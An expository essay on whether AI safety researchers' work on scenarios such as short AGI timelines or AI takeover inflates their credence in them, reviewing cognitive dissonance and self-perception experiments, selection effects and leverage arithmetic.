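# Psychological mechanisms that turn acting on an AI scenario into believing it

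## What it would mean for acting on an AI scenario to change belief in it

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) deals largely with systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have to plan around scenarios, which are descriptions of how AI might develop. Two scenarios guide much of this planning. In the short-timelines scenario, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), arrives within a few years. In the other, AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests escape control and take over. A researcher may plan around such a scenario because it seems likely, or may think it unlikely but plan around it anyway because the work would matter most if it came true.

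Psychologists have studied since the 1950s how people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have already done. If AI researchers do the same, someone who starts working on a scenario they consider unlikely may come to consider it likely without seeing any new evidence. Funders, officials and students treat researchers' probabilities as expert testimony about AI, so they would be relying on estimates that partly reflect the researchers' choice of job.

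### People who have acted on a scenario

Nate Soares left Google in 2014 to join the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit of which he is now president, according to NDTV's *Ex-Google Engineer Warns AI Could Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. He has paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade. In an interview covered by Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he explained that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 50%. Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, left, and now writes for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* quotes a Forbes interview in which she said she worried that she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years of safety work there. In posts quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher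 Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* (2025), he wrote that he could not think about how much to save for retirement without wondering whether humanity would survive that long.

In all three accounts, the belief came before the decision. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a somewhat different reason in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). He was keeping money out of his retirement account so that he could reach it in a disaster, a sensible precaution even for someone who thinks the disaster will probably not happen.

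Cases like these show how far people will go in acting on a scenario, but not whether the belief led to the action or the action strengthened the belief. Soares's figure dates from 2026 and his last contribution from about ten years earlier, by which time he had also changed employer. The 2026 interview would read the same whether he had held 50% all along or had started at 10% and climbed.

### The leverage argument

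The question is most pressing for people who act on a scenario without believing it. They follow the leverage argument, which holds that people should work on the scenario where effort would achieve most, even if that scenario is unlikely. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It distinguishes the probability of a scenario from leverage, the impact that a given strategy can be expected to have if the scenario is true.

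Suppose a researcher's credence in very short timelines, meaning the probability they assign to them, is 15%. A year of work on that scenario is worth 10 units if it is true and nothing if it is false. A year of work for a slower world is worth 1 unit if the short-timelines scenario is false and nothing if it is true. The expected value is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units for the year on short timelines and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 units for the year on a slower world. The researcher should therefore work on short timelines while still expecting them not to happen. The calculation uses the 15% credence but gives no reason to change it. If no relevant evidence turns up over the next year, the researcher's credence should still be 15%.

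The strength of the argument depends on the leverage. If effort is worth L times as much in the scenario as outside it, working on the scenario is the better choice whenever the credence exceeds 1/(1 + L). This threshold is about 9% when L is 10 and 33% when L is 2, so with L at 2 the researcher with a credence of 15% should do something else.

Whether short timelines have high leverage is in dispute. The usual argument that they do is that fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of takeover is greater. Forethought replies that longer timelines leave room to build up money, staff and understanding, and estimates that a future without takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if this happens by 2027. At the upper figure, the 2027 scenario has higher leverage only for someone who could cut the risk of takeover by more than 1.5 percentage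 points there for every point they could cut it in the 2035 scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers can do this but doubts that funders can. It describes its figures as rough, but they imply that a researcher who could cut the risk by three points in the early scenario and one in the later would have a leverage of only about 2, far below 10.

That gap affects how much motive a researcher has to believe the scenario more strongly. With a leverage of 10, a researcher with a credence of 15% doesn't need a higher one, because the work is already justified. With a leverage of 2, a researcher who has already moved city and changed career for the scenario would find it very convenient to have a credence of 35%.

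### Belief drift

Belief drift is a rise in credence that comes from acting on a scenario rather than from evidence for it. The size of a drift can be measured using odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 15% is odds of 3 to 17, or 0.18, and a credence of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the old odds by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Going from 15% to 30% takes evidence that is 17/7, or about 2.4, times likelier if the claim is true. A researcher who drifts that far has changed their belief as if they had seen such evidence, for instance a test result that had a 60% chance of appearing under short timelines and a 25% chance otherwise.

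Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, turn the multiplication into addition, so evidence of a given strength moves a person the same distance wherever they start. In natural logarithms, the move from 15% to 30% runs from −1.73 to −0.85, a distance of 0.89. The same distance takes someone from 50% to 71%, or from 1% to 2.4%. In percentage points, the shift from 1% would look trivial and the shift from 15% would look serious, though the imaginary evidence behind them is equally strong.

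In the worked example, the drift would not harm the choice of project, because work on the scenario already wins at 15% and wins by more at 30%. It would harm decisions that don't depend on leverage. A draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, proposes that people estimate the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. Someone whose credence in an arrival before retirement drifted from 15% to 30% without any evidence would cut their contributions from 85% of the normal amount to 70%. They would also give the higher number to anyone who asked for an expert view.

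*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by a former researcher on a US programme about bias in intelligence analysis, tries to quantify bias in this field by expressing each bias as a factor that multiplies the odds. For a person who selects evidence carefully but stays attached to a preferred way of framing the problem, the combined factor is 2.3, enough to turn a warranted 50% into 69%. It would turn a warranted 15% into 29%, almost exactly the drift in the example. This match is no reason for confidence, because the factors for framing are admitted guesses, the factors for social influence largely copy the individual ones, and the total covers bias in general, whatever the person is working on.

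An informal exercise comes closer to the step from acting to believing. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, the organiser of a planning workshop describes asking three junior alignment researchers to write a complete plan for a level of a puzzle game before making any move. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption held, then gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. Each tried three times, with a new assumption each time. All nine assumptions were false, and only one participant ever lowered the estimate, to 60%. The organiser connects this with a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that some people adopt a questionable assumption because all is lost without it, which is a leverage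 argument, and that others drift into belief by finding reasons why the assumption was never questionable.

The session had only three participants and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence, and a later session with more experienced participants went better. The players also knew that the level had a solution. When a solvable level looks impossible without some assumption, that is evidence for the assumption, so part of the jump to 70% was justified. AI researchers have no similar guarantee that their problems can be solved.

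### Selection, learning and colleagues

Suppose a survey finds that researchers who work on a scenario consider it much more likely than comparable people who do not. Drift and three other processes would each produce that result.

Selection is the tendency of people who already believe a scenario to choose to work on it. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for the field, and 200 of them give the scenario a 50% probability while the other 800 give it 10%, for an average of 18%. Suppose also that 40% of the first group and 5% of the second enter the field.

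| | All qualified people | Enter the field | Stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 50% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Credence of 10% | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Average credence | 18% | 37% | 15% |

The field's average is now more than twice that of outsiders, though nobody changed their mind. Selection also continues after people join. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* describes how people who find an uncommon claim unconvincing drop out at various points in the argument, until those who remain are both the experts and the believers, whether or not the claim is true. If half of the 40 doubters in the example leave after a few years, the field's average rises to 42%, again without anyone changing their mind. A rising average is therefore weak evidence of drift unless the survey follows the same individuals. Rapid growth makes the average even harder to interpret. Applications to MATS,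 a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, so surveys of the field in two different years could easily reach two different populations.

Learning is a change in credence caused by evidence encountered while doing the work. Someone who tests unreleased models may see them do things that nobody outside the company has seen, and should update their estimate. Evidence can also influence the decision to stay in the field. Joshua Clymer, a Columbia student who was spending part of a gap year at the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace that he did not expect to return to his degree, and cited GPT-4 as a reason to think there would be no computer science job for him when he finished.

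In practice, learning is hard to separate from drift because work also affects what a person reads. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* cites a meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues (2009) in which people choosing what to read favoured material that agreed with them (odds ratio 1.92). A researcher working on short timelines who reads mostly about fast progress is responding to a lopsided sample of real evidence. If their confidence in short timelines rises as a result, it is reasonable to count as learning the rise that balanced reading would have produced, and to count any excess as drift, provided the work caused the imbalance.

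The remaining rival explanation is the influence of colleagues. People who take a new job get new colleagues, and it is often sensible to give weight to what informed colleagues think. But they can count the same judgment twice. For example, colleague A may study the evidence and say 40%, and colleague B may say 40% mostly because A did. A newcomer who hears both then mistakes them for two independent estimates. Some forecasters guard against this by stating one probability based on their own reasoning and another that also takes other people's views into account. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* recommends the practice and finds it rare.

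Drift and social influence are hard to separate in a real office, but they predict different patterns of belief change. If colleagues cause the shift, an accountant in the same office should shift along with the researchers. If acting on the scenario causes it, a researcher who works on it alone should shift too.

### Random assignment and the size of an effect

Asking researchers why they believe what they do is not a reliable way to choose among these explanations, because people have limited access to the causes of their own beliefs, including beliefs they have given up. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, someone who had planned a career in AI safety abandons the plan after tracing most of the belief behind it to self-aggrandising motivated reasoning, misleading language and arbitrary starting figures. That account is candid but could still be mistaken about the causes.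 Outside observers may not be able to identify them either. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* reports a proof by Little (2025) that when an observer has only a rough indicator of someone's motives and no measure of their earlier beliefs, a perfectly rational person who started from different beliefs could have produced the same responses.

Random assignment removes the selection problem. If a coin flip decides which of the 1,000 people work on the scenario, about 100 of the believers and 400 of the doubters will land in each half. Both halves will then start near 18%, typically differing by a point or so by chance. Believers can no longer sort themselves into the field, so if the halves differ clearly a year later, the assignment caused the difference. Random assignment also tends to balance every other trait that might separate the groups, including traits nobody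 thought to measure.

Assigning people to work on an AI scenario would not rule out the influence of learning or colleagues, since they would still meet new evidence and new people. Psychologists control for these influences by giving up realism. They assign a brief task instead of a career, hold the information constant and measure attitudes immediately afterwards. In an experiment by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), again described in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, participants took a personality test and were told that their result matched the character of a particular nation, whose team they then joined. Even this weak allegiance produced a small but statistically significant bias in how they judged misinformation. The experimenters had actually chosen the nation at random, so earlier loyalties could not explain the bias.

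Such experiments use different scales, so researchers compare their results using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, a measure of how much individuals vary around their average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In one line of research on political bias, a d of 0.5 is roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. Among the 1,000 people above, credences have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so a d of 0.5 would be a drift of 8 points, from an average of 18% to 26%. In a population whose credences varied less to begin with, the same d would be a smaller drift.

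The measure also shows how badly selection can mislead. The gap in the table between the field (37%) and the outsiders (15%) is a d of about 1.5. Few social psychology experiments report a difference that large, yet here selection produces it without any psychological effect.

### The argument in five premises

Four mechanisms might turn acting on a scenario into believing it. Cognitive dissonance is discomfort from holding inconsistent thoughts, which people supposedly relieve by changing one of them. Self-perception is inferring one's own attitudes from one's conduct, as an outside observer would. Effort justification is valuing something more because it was hard to obtain. Sunk commitment is an unrecoverable investment of money, time or reputation that still influences a person's choices or judgement. A strong competing explanation is self-persuasion, which is coming to believe a position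 by producing arguments for it. Researchers regularly produce such arguments as part of their job.

To get from these mechanisms to belief drift among AI researchers, an argument needs five premises.

1. The mechanisms produce real shifts, in experiments that assign people at random and that other laboratories can repeat.
2. The shifts reach probabilities and not only liking. A researcher may come to find work on takeover more worthwhile, or more a part of who they are, and still give takeover the same 15%.
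3. The shifts occur even when the action already has a stated reason. The leverage argument supplies one. Someone who can say "I think this is unlikely, but my work counts for most if it happens" has no obvious inconsistency to repair.
4. The shifts survive expertise and evidence. Expert intuition tends to be good where feedback is quick and clear, and forecasts of advanced AI get little of it. The two scenarios differ here, however. A prediction of AGI by the end of 2027 will meet its deadline, whereas a takeover that has not happened yet remains possible.
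5. The shifts show in AI researchers themselves, over and above what selection and learning would produce, and with the influence of colleagues taken into account.

The argument requires every premise to be true, and framing an argument this way affects how plausible its conclusion looks. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* illustrates this with two well-known estimates of AI risk. Joe Carlsmith listed six steps that must all occur for a catastrophe and arrived at about 5%. Soares listed conditions that must all hold for a good outcome and put catastrophe above 90%. Requiring five premises favours the sceptic in the same way. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only a third of the time. But any one of the four mechanisms would be enough to satisfy the first premise, and the premises are not independent, since an effect strong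 enough to show in working researchers would already have satisfied most of the others.

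## Cognitive dissonance between action and belief

The American social psychologist Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Of the four mechanisms, it links action to belief most directly, because people can relieve the discomfort of acting against a belief by changing the belief. The theory predicts that a researcher who works on a scenario while thinking it unlikely will drift toward believing it only if the work and the doubt actually conflict. Experiments on the theory have had mixed results, and the largest failed to find its best-known effect.

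### From inconsistency to discomfort

In this theory, a cognition is anything a person knows or thinks, including what they know about their own behaviour. Two cognitions are dissonant if, leaving everything else aside, one would lead us to expect the opposite of the other, and consonant if they fit together. People can reduce dissonance in several ways.

FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of Paul, who eats meat although this conflicts with his values. He could change a belief, by convincing himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals, or change his behavior, by giving up meat. He could also add a reason for eating it, such as a doctor's advice to get more protein, or play down the conflict by deciding that one man's diet hardly matters. Only the first option changes his belief about the harm to animals, and the theory does not predict which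 option a person will choose.

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) describes how much pressure people feel to change a private opinion after publicly stating the opposite. The total dissonance depends on the fraction D/(D + C), where D is the sum of everything that clashes with having made the statement and C is the sum of everything that fits with it, such as a reward or a threat. If the private opinion counts for 4 and the reward counts for 1, the fraction is 4/5, or 0.8. If the reward counts for 12, the fraction is 4/16, or 0.25. The larger reward gives the speaker a good reason for having made the statement, so there is less pressure to change the opinion.

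A reward barely large enough to get someone to act should therefore change their mind the most. They would refuse to act for less, and a larger reward would give them a better excuse for acting, so they would have less need to change their mind. Psychologists call this effect insufficient justification. The prediction contradicts the intuition that people are more likely to adopt a view the more they are rewarded for expressing it.

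### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it again, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said that the assistant who usually told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were could not come that day, and he offered the student either 1 dollar or 20 dollars to stand in. The next participant was a young woman who secretly worked for the experimenters. A control group did the tasks but was not asked to praise them.

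Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked for ratings, supposedly for a psychology department survey of its experiments. These were the average ratings on the two questions most closely related to the lie.

| Scale from −5 to +5 | Control | 1 dollar | 20 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable the tasks were | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Wish to join a similar experiment | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

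Students who received 1 dollar rated enjoyment 1.4 points higher than those who received 20, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time if the payment had no effect. The published test statistic implies an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 0.7. The 20-dollar group did not differ reliably from the control group. Differences on the second question follow the same pattern but are less reliable.

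The idea that the 1-dollar students persuaded themselves by praising the tasks more vigorously cannot explain the difference between the two groups. Festinger and Carlsmith had recorded the conversations, and raters who did not know the payments judged the 20-dollar students slightly more convincing, if anything.

The students could also have justified the lie by deciding that the research was important, since the experimenter had told them the lie was necessary for it. The 1-dollar group rated the experiment's scientific value higher than the 20-dollar group did, but not reliably, and its rating barely differed from the control group's.

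The exclusions are a weak point. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 students who had become suspicious, refused the money, told the woman the truth or asked for her phone number so that they could explain later. Seven were in the 1-dollar group, four were in the 20-dollar group and none were in the control group. Students who would not call a dull task fun for a dollar may have found it especially dull. If so, excluding them raised the average rating among those who remained, introducing selection bias despite the random assignment. With only 20 students left in each group, a few such exclusions could affect the result.

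Psychologists have also disagreed about what produces the pressure. Daryl Bem explained the ratings without appealing to discomfort, as inferences the students drew from their own conduct. Others accepted the discomfort but disagreed about its cause. Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio argued in 1984 that inconsistency is not enough, and that people must feel responsible for a foreseeable bad outcome, such as misleading the woman in the waiting room. Elliot Aronson attributed the discomfort to a threat to the self, since a person who thinks of himself as honest has just told a lie. Eddie Harmon-Jones holds that inconsistent thoughts are unpleasant because they interfere with effective action, and that people who have committed to a course of action bring their thoughts into line so they can carry it out.

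### The replication in 39 laboratories

The 1959 study was an induced-compliance experiment, in which people act or argue against their own view and then report what they think. Later experimenters mostly varied freedom of choice instead of payment, telling some participants that they were free to refuse and simply instructing the rest. By the same reasoning, participants who could have refused should change their attitude more, because they have less of an excuse than those who can explain the act by the instruction.

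Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and published their plan of analysis before collecting data. In nearly every laboratory the topic was a substantial rise in tuition fees, which students strongly opposed.

At most sites, students had reported their attitude to the policy at least a week earlier. In the laboratory, they learned that a university committee was considering the rise and had enough arguments against it. They were then asked to write only arguments in favour, in three short paragraphs that they believed would go to the committee, and had up to five minutes to do so. An experimenter told one group to begin. In a second group, the experimenter stressed that taking part was voluntary, waited for the student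 to agree and handed over a consent form to sign. A third group had the same free choice but wrote about other policies that future committees might consider. Including this group allows researchers to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of writing against one's own view.

The team analysed data from 3,822 people. They had excluded students who guessed the study's purpose, were about to leave the university or were disturbed during the session, and one laboratory that lost too many participants.

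| Average | For the rise, free choice | For the rise, instructed | Other topics, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Favoured the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

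The students who could refuse felt much freer than those who simply received an instruction (d = 0.77), yet their attitudes ended up nearly the same (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). An effect at the top of that interval would be less than a tenth of a point on the nine-point scale. When Vaidis and colleagues measured each person's change since the earlier survey, the top of the interval was 0.11, still a very small effect. Averaging four attitude questions instead of using one made no difference, and neither did removing people who had refused to write or had argued the wrong way. The last check matters because many earlier experimenters removed such people, and so lost the participants whose attitudes were probably hardest to shift.

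Students who freely argued for the rise, against their own view, ended up more favourable to it than those who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34). But they had only gone from opposing it very strongly to opposing it slightly less strongly, with an average of 2.6 on a scale where 5 is the midpoint.

The third group's attitudes also rose, by 0.47, although those students had not argued for anything similar. This may be partly because people who start near the bottom of a scale have little room to move except upwards. Without that group as a comparison, about half of the one-point rise among the essay writers would have looked like an effect of the essay.

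If discomfort pushes people to change their attitudes, it should accompany the change. The essay writers felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the third group. But among students who had freely argued for the rise, those who reported more discomfort ended up less favourable to it, and adjusting statistically for discomfort made the effect of the essay larger instead of smaller. Vaidis and colleagues do not regard this as decisive, because they asked about discomfort only after the attitude questions. Students who had already changed their minds may have felt better by then and remembered the writing as easier than it was. Even so, the data do not show that discomfort produced the shift. Arguing for the rise may simply have persuaded some students of its merits.

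Among the 1,000 qualified people in the earlier example, a d of 0.26 would amount to a drift of about 4 points. It would move a researcher from 15% to 19%, as if they had seen evidence that was about 1.3 times more likely if the scenario were true than if it were false. However, the students reported only whether they favoured the policy. In a preliminary study, Vaidis and colleagues had asked other students whether such policies were likely to be introduced, but they did not ask the essay writers whether a fee rise had come to seem more likely. The experiment is therefore evidence of a small shift in approval and does not show whether credence moves as well.

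### Small studies and large effects

The replication followed a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, in which students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had 30 participants, 10 in each group, and its result corresponds to an effect size of d = 2.40, which would leave little overlap between the groups. Two meta-analyses of induced-compliance experiments had found average effects of 0.81 and 0.51.

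*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), a reply to critics by members of the replication team, examined 104 earlier studies that had used essays and varied choice. The median study had 13.5 people per condition. None of the studies was preregistered, and only two had public data. In a simple comparison of two groups that small, a difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only if the observed d is about 0.8 or more. If researchers publish mainly significant results, published effects will be mostly large whether the true effect is moderate, tiny or absent. An average of 0.81 is therefore weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests.

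Critics questioned whether the replication had created the right conditions. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the instructed students did not feel powerless. Their average rating of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier experiments. If both groups felt reasonably free, both may have experienced dissonance and changed their attitudes equally, which would also explain why they differed from the third group.

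Sleegers and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that nine earlier studies reported even more perceived freedom among instructed participants, and that the original experimenters counted those results in favour of the theory. The theory also has no agreed threshold below which freedom stops mattering. Some of its supporters think attitude change grows steadily with freedom. On that view, a difference as large as 6.50 versus 4.44 should have had some effect, even if neither group felt coerced.

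Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free each participant had felt instead of by randomly assigned condition. Among those who wrote against their own view, only the ones who reported high freedom had brought their attitudes into line with the essay, as the original theory would predict. But this comparison is not randomised. Students who strongly oppose higher fees may both feel less free when writing in favour of them and be harder to persuade, so conviction could explain both their freedom rating and their attitude. Sleegers and colleagues add that among students who had written about other topics, those who felt freer changed their attitudes less, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

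The critics also suggested that a short unrelated task before the essay had made the topic seem less important, and that students had blamed the pandemic for their discomfort. Blaming the pandemic should have weakened the essay's effect too, but that effect still appeared. Sleegers and colleagues respond to the first suggestion that people are nearly always in the middle of some task. If a short task is enough to prevent dissonance, the mechanism can hardly matter much outside the laboratory, including for researchers, whose working weeks contain many such interruptions.

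The replication undermines the many induced-compliance experiments in which freedom of choice decided whether people changed their minds. Those experiments had been among the theory's main supports. As Sleegers and colleagues say, the replication doesn't refute the whole theory. It tested one procedure, and it varied freedom of choice rather than payment.

### The free-choice experiments

Experiments in which people choose between two things they like, without having to argue for anything, also support the theory. The rejected option's good features and the chosen option's flaws are dissonant with the choice, so the theory predicts that people will come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less.

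This is closer to a researcher's position than the essay is. A researcher who finds it hard to choose between working on short timelines and working on a slower world must give up whatever was attractive about the project they turn down.

Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956) reported the first such experiment. Brehm asked 225 female students to rate eight products on a scale from 1 to 8. Most of them then chose one of two products to keep, and all of them rated the products again. When the two options had started with similar ratings and the students received no further information about them, the gap in favour of the chosen product widened by 0.92 points, after correction for the tendency of ratings to drift back towards the average. When the initial ratings were further apart, the gap widened by 0.62. Students who received a product as a gift did not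 come to value it more, so ownership alone could not explain the change.

Brehm left out 48 students who had chosen the product they originally rated lower. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen argue that treating people differently according to what they chose can produce the whole pattern without any change of preference. This can happen because a rating is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and a later choice gives more information about it.

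Suppose 100 students rate the products in a hurry, and all of them put the toaster one point above the lamp. In fact, 75 prefer the toaster by two points and 25 prefer the lamp by two points. The average preference is (75 × 2 − 25 × 2)/100 = 1 point for the toaster, so the ratings are right on average. Each student then chooses the product they prefer and rates both again, more carefully. If the experimenter drops the 25 who chose the lamp, the toaster's lead among the remaining 75 grows from one point to two. A comparison group that makes no choice still contains both kinds of student, so its average stays at one point. None of the students' preferences changed, but the experimenter will conclude that choosing changed them.

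Brehm checked the students he had left out and reported that their ratings, if anything, had also moved in favour of what they chose. This check offers limited reassurance, because ratings can move that way without any change in what people like. In the example, the 25 lamp choosers rate the lamp one point below the toaster at first and two points above it later, even though their preferences stay the same.

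Chen and Risen find the same problem in Egan, Santos and Bloom's experiment on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Suppose a child has rated items A, B and C equally and then picks A over B. The experimenters expected a child whose preferences had not changed to then choose B over C half the time. But children rarely like three things exactly equally. Of the six possible orders of preference, three have A above B, and in two of those three C is also above B. A child whose preferences had not changed should therefore choose B only about a third of the time. The children chose it 37% of the time.

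To test the argument, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. Among those who chose after it, the prints they later chose had already moved up in the second ranking relative to the ones they rejected, so the choice could not have caused the change.

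Part of the classic effect is thus an artefact, but choosing may still influence preferences. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found an error in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof, though they recover a version of the result. They also note that the effect appears in experiments where people choose blindly, so their choices cannot reveal existing preferences. In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), Enisman and colleagues pooled experiments designed to avoid the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences. This is now the stronger of the two lines of evidence for dissonance, but it concerns how much people like things, not how probable they think them.

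The artefact can look like belief drift even in a study that follows the same researchers over several years, a design that seems to rule out selection because it compares each person with their earlier self. For example, many people might answer 15% in a quick survey when, after careful thought, some would say 25% and others 5%. Those who would say 25% are more likely to take jobs on short timelines. If everyone answers a second survey more carefully, the average among those who took the jobs will have risen above 15%, even if nobody's considered opinion has changed. Comparing them with people who did not take the jobs would make the error worse, because that group's average will have fallen.

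### The researcher at 15%

The researcher from the earlier example thinks there is a 15% chance that timelines are very short, and that effort is worth ten times as much if they are. The researcher's cognitions include "I work on short timelines" and "short timelines are probably false". These are dissonant if the second, taken alone, would lead us to expect the opposite of the first.

People can often prepare for an outcome they don't expect without feeling any dissonance. A homeowner who buys fire insurance every year while expecting the house to stay standing has no inconsistency to resolve by coming to expect a fire. A researcher who thinks of work on an AI scenario as insurance is in the same position. The students at Stanford were in a different position because each had told someone that the tasks were enjoyable, which contradicted what he thought of them.

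Most people, though, prefer to spend their careers on things they believe will matter, so a researcher may feel some tension between the work and the 15% credence even after accepting the insurance comparison. Like the 20 dollars, the leverage argument adds to C, the reasons that fit with the conduct, and so lowers the fraction D/(D + C). A leverage of 10 is a strong reason to do the work, which leaves the researcher little need to revise the credence. Taken literally, dissonance theory therefore predicts little or no drift in the person whose belief drift seemed most worrying.

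The rival versions of the theory mostly agree. On Cooper and Fazio's account, the researcher would feel dissonance only if they felt responsible for some harm, perhaps for drawing money away from more probable dangers. On Aronson's, the work would have to threaten the researcher's view of themselves as sensible and honest, and someone who can explain the expected-value calculation has a ready defence. Harmon-Jones's account gives more cause for concern. If doubt makes it harder to carry out a plan, then a person who has to work urgently every day on a 15% possibility has a motive to stop doubting it, however good the original reason for the plan.

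### When the reason is too thin

How much protection the leverage argument gives depends on the amount of leverage. With a leverage of 2, as in the earlier calculation, the researcher should do something else. A researcher who stays in the job anyway is closer to the student paid 1 dollar, because they have a reason, but it barely justifies what they are doing.

Such a researcher can restore the balance by raising the credence from 15% to 33%, which would be belief drift. They could instead raise their estimate of the leverage. At a credence of 15%, the two kinds of work break even when the leverage is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Because the leverage is so uncertain, it may feel easier to raise the estimate from 2 to 6 than to more than double a credence that colleagues know about. This would be a way of adding a reason, and a survey of probabilities alone would not detect it.

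The leverage argument is also a weak justification when it is not the person's real reason. Someone may have joined a project because a friend worked there or because it was the only job on offer, and learned the argument later. Festinger's fraction weights each reason by its importance to the person, so an argument that a researcher can recite but has never relied on will not reduce the dissonance much.

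A reason for working on a scenario also does not justify everything else a researcher does about it. The leverage argument does not give someone with a credence of 15% a reason to announce that AGI will arrive by 2027, or to stop saving for retirement entirely. A researcher who says in a funding application that short timelines are likely, while privately thinking them unlikely, has contradicted their own belief, just as the Stanford students did. The grant may itself be a reason for making the statement, and going by the 1959 results, a small grant would put more pressure on the belief than a large one.

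These predictions rest on insufficient justification, the idea that people who have a good enough reason to act against a belief will keep that belief. The failure to find a choice effect casts doubt on this idea. Students who were instructed to argue for higher fees had such a reason, but their attitudes ended up no different from those of students who could have refused. The instructed students were also more favourable to higher fees than students who wrote about other topics (d of about 0.28). If an experimenter's instruction did not prevent this shift, there is less reason to be confident that the leverage argument would.

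The comparison is limited because the two reasons differ in kind. Someone else gave the students their excuse in seconds, whereas a researcher may have thought about leverage for months and made it part of how they see the job. The instructed students also felt fairly free, so the excuse may not have mattered much to them. Finally, their shift came from five minutes of arguing for a policy. Researchers who follow the leverage argument don't have to argue that a scenario is likely, and many spend their days building tests or running experiments.

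Two researchers might both start with 15% credence in short timelines and accept a leverage of 10. One designs AI containment measures that would matter only if timelines are short, and the other writes papers arguing that they are. If the insufficient justification account is correct, the leverage argument should protect the first researcher fully, and the second at least partly, against a rise in credence. Both would be at greater risk if they came to doubt the leverage. If the pattern in the replication applies instead, the quality of their reasons will make little difference, and only the second researcher's credence is likely to rise.

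## Self-perception as inference from one's own conduct

Beliefs might drift without any conflict between the work and the doubt. In papers from 1967 and 1972, the American psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people often learn what they think by noticing what they do. Someone with no opinion of a café may realise that they go there every week and conclude that they must like it. A researcher who has never settled on a probability for short timelines could arrive at one the same way, by noticing that they have spent two years preparing for them.

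### Bem's observers

Psychology Fanatic's *Self-Perception Theory* quotes the theory's two claims from Bem's 1972 paper. The first is that people come to know their attitudes and feelings partly by inferring them from their own behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs. The second is that, to the extent that inner cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", a person is in the same position as an outside observer, who must rely on the behaviour and circumstances. For example, someone who wonders how much they care about recycling may well think about what they do with their bottles, whereas someone with toothache can feel the pain directly.

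The circumstances matter because they determine how much a person can infer from his behaviour. A Stanford student who remembers praising the spools and pegs for 1 dollar can conclude that he must have enjoyed them a little, since a dollar isn't much reason to lie. If he got 20 dollars, the money explains the praise, so he can't infer from it that he enjoyed the tasks. Bem's theory therefore predicts the same ratings as dissonance theory, without requiring the student to feel discomfort or to have disliked the tasks.

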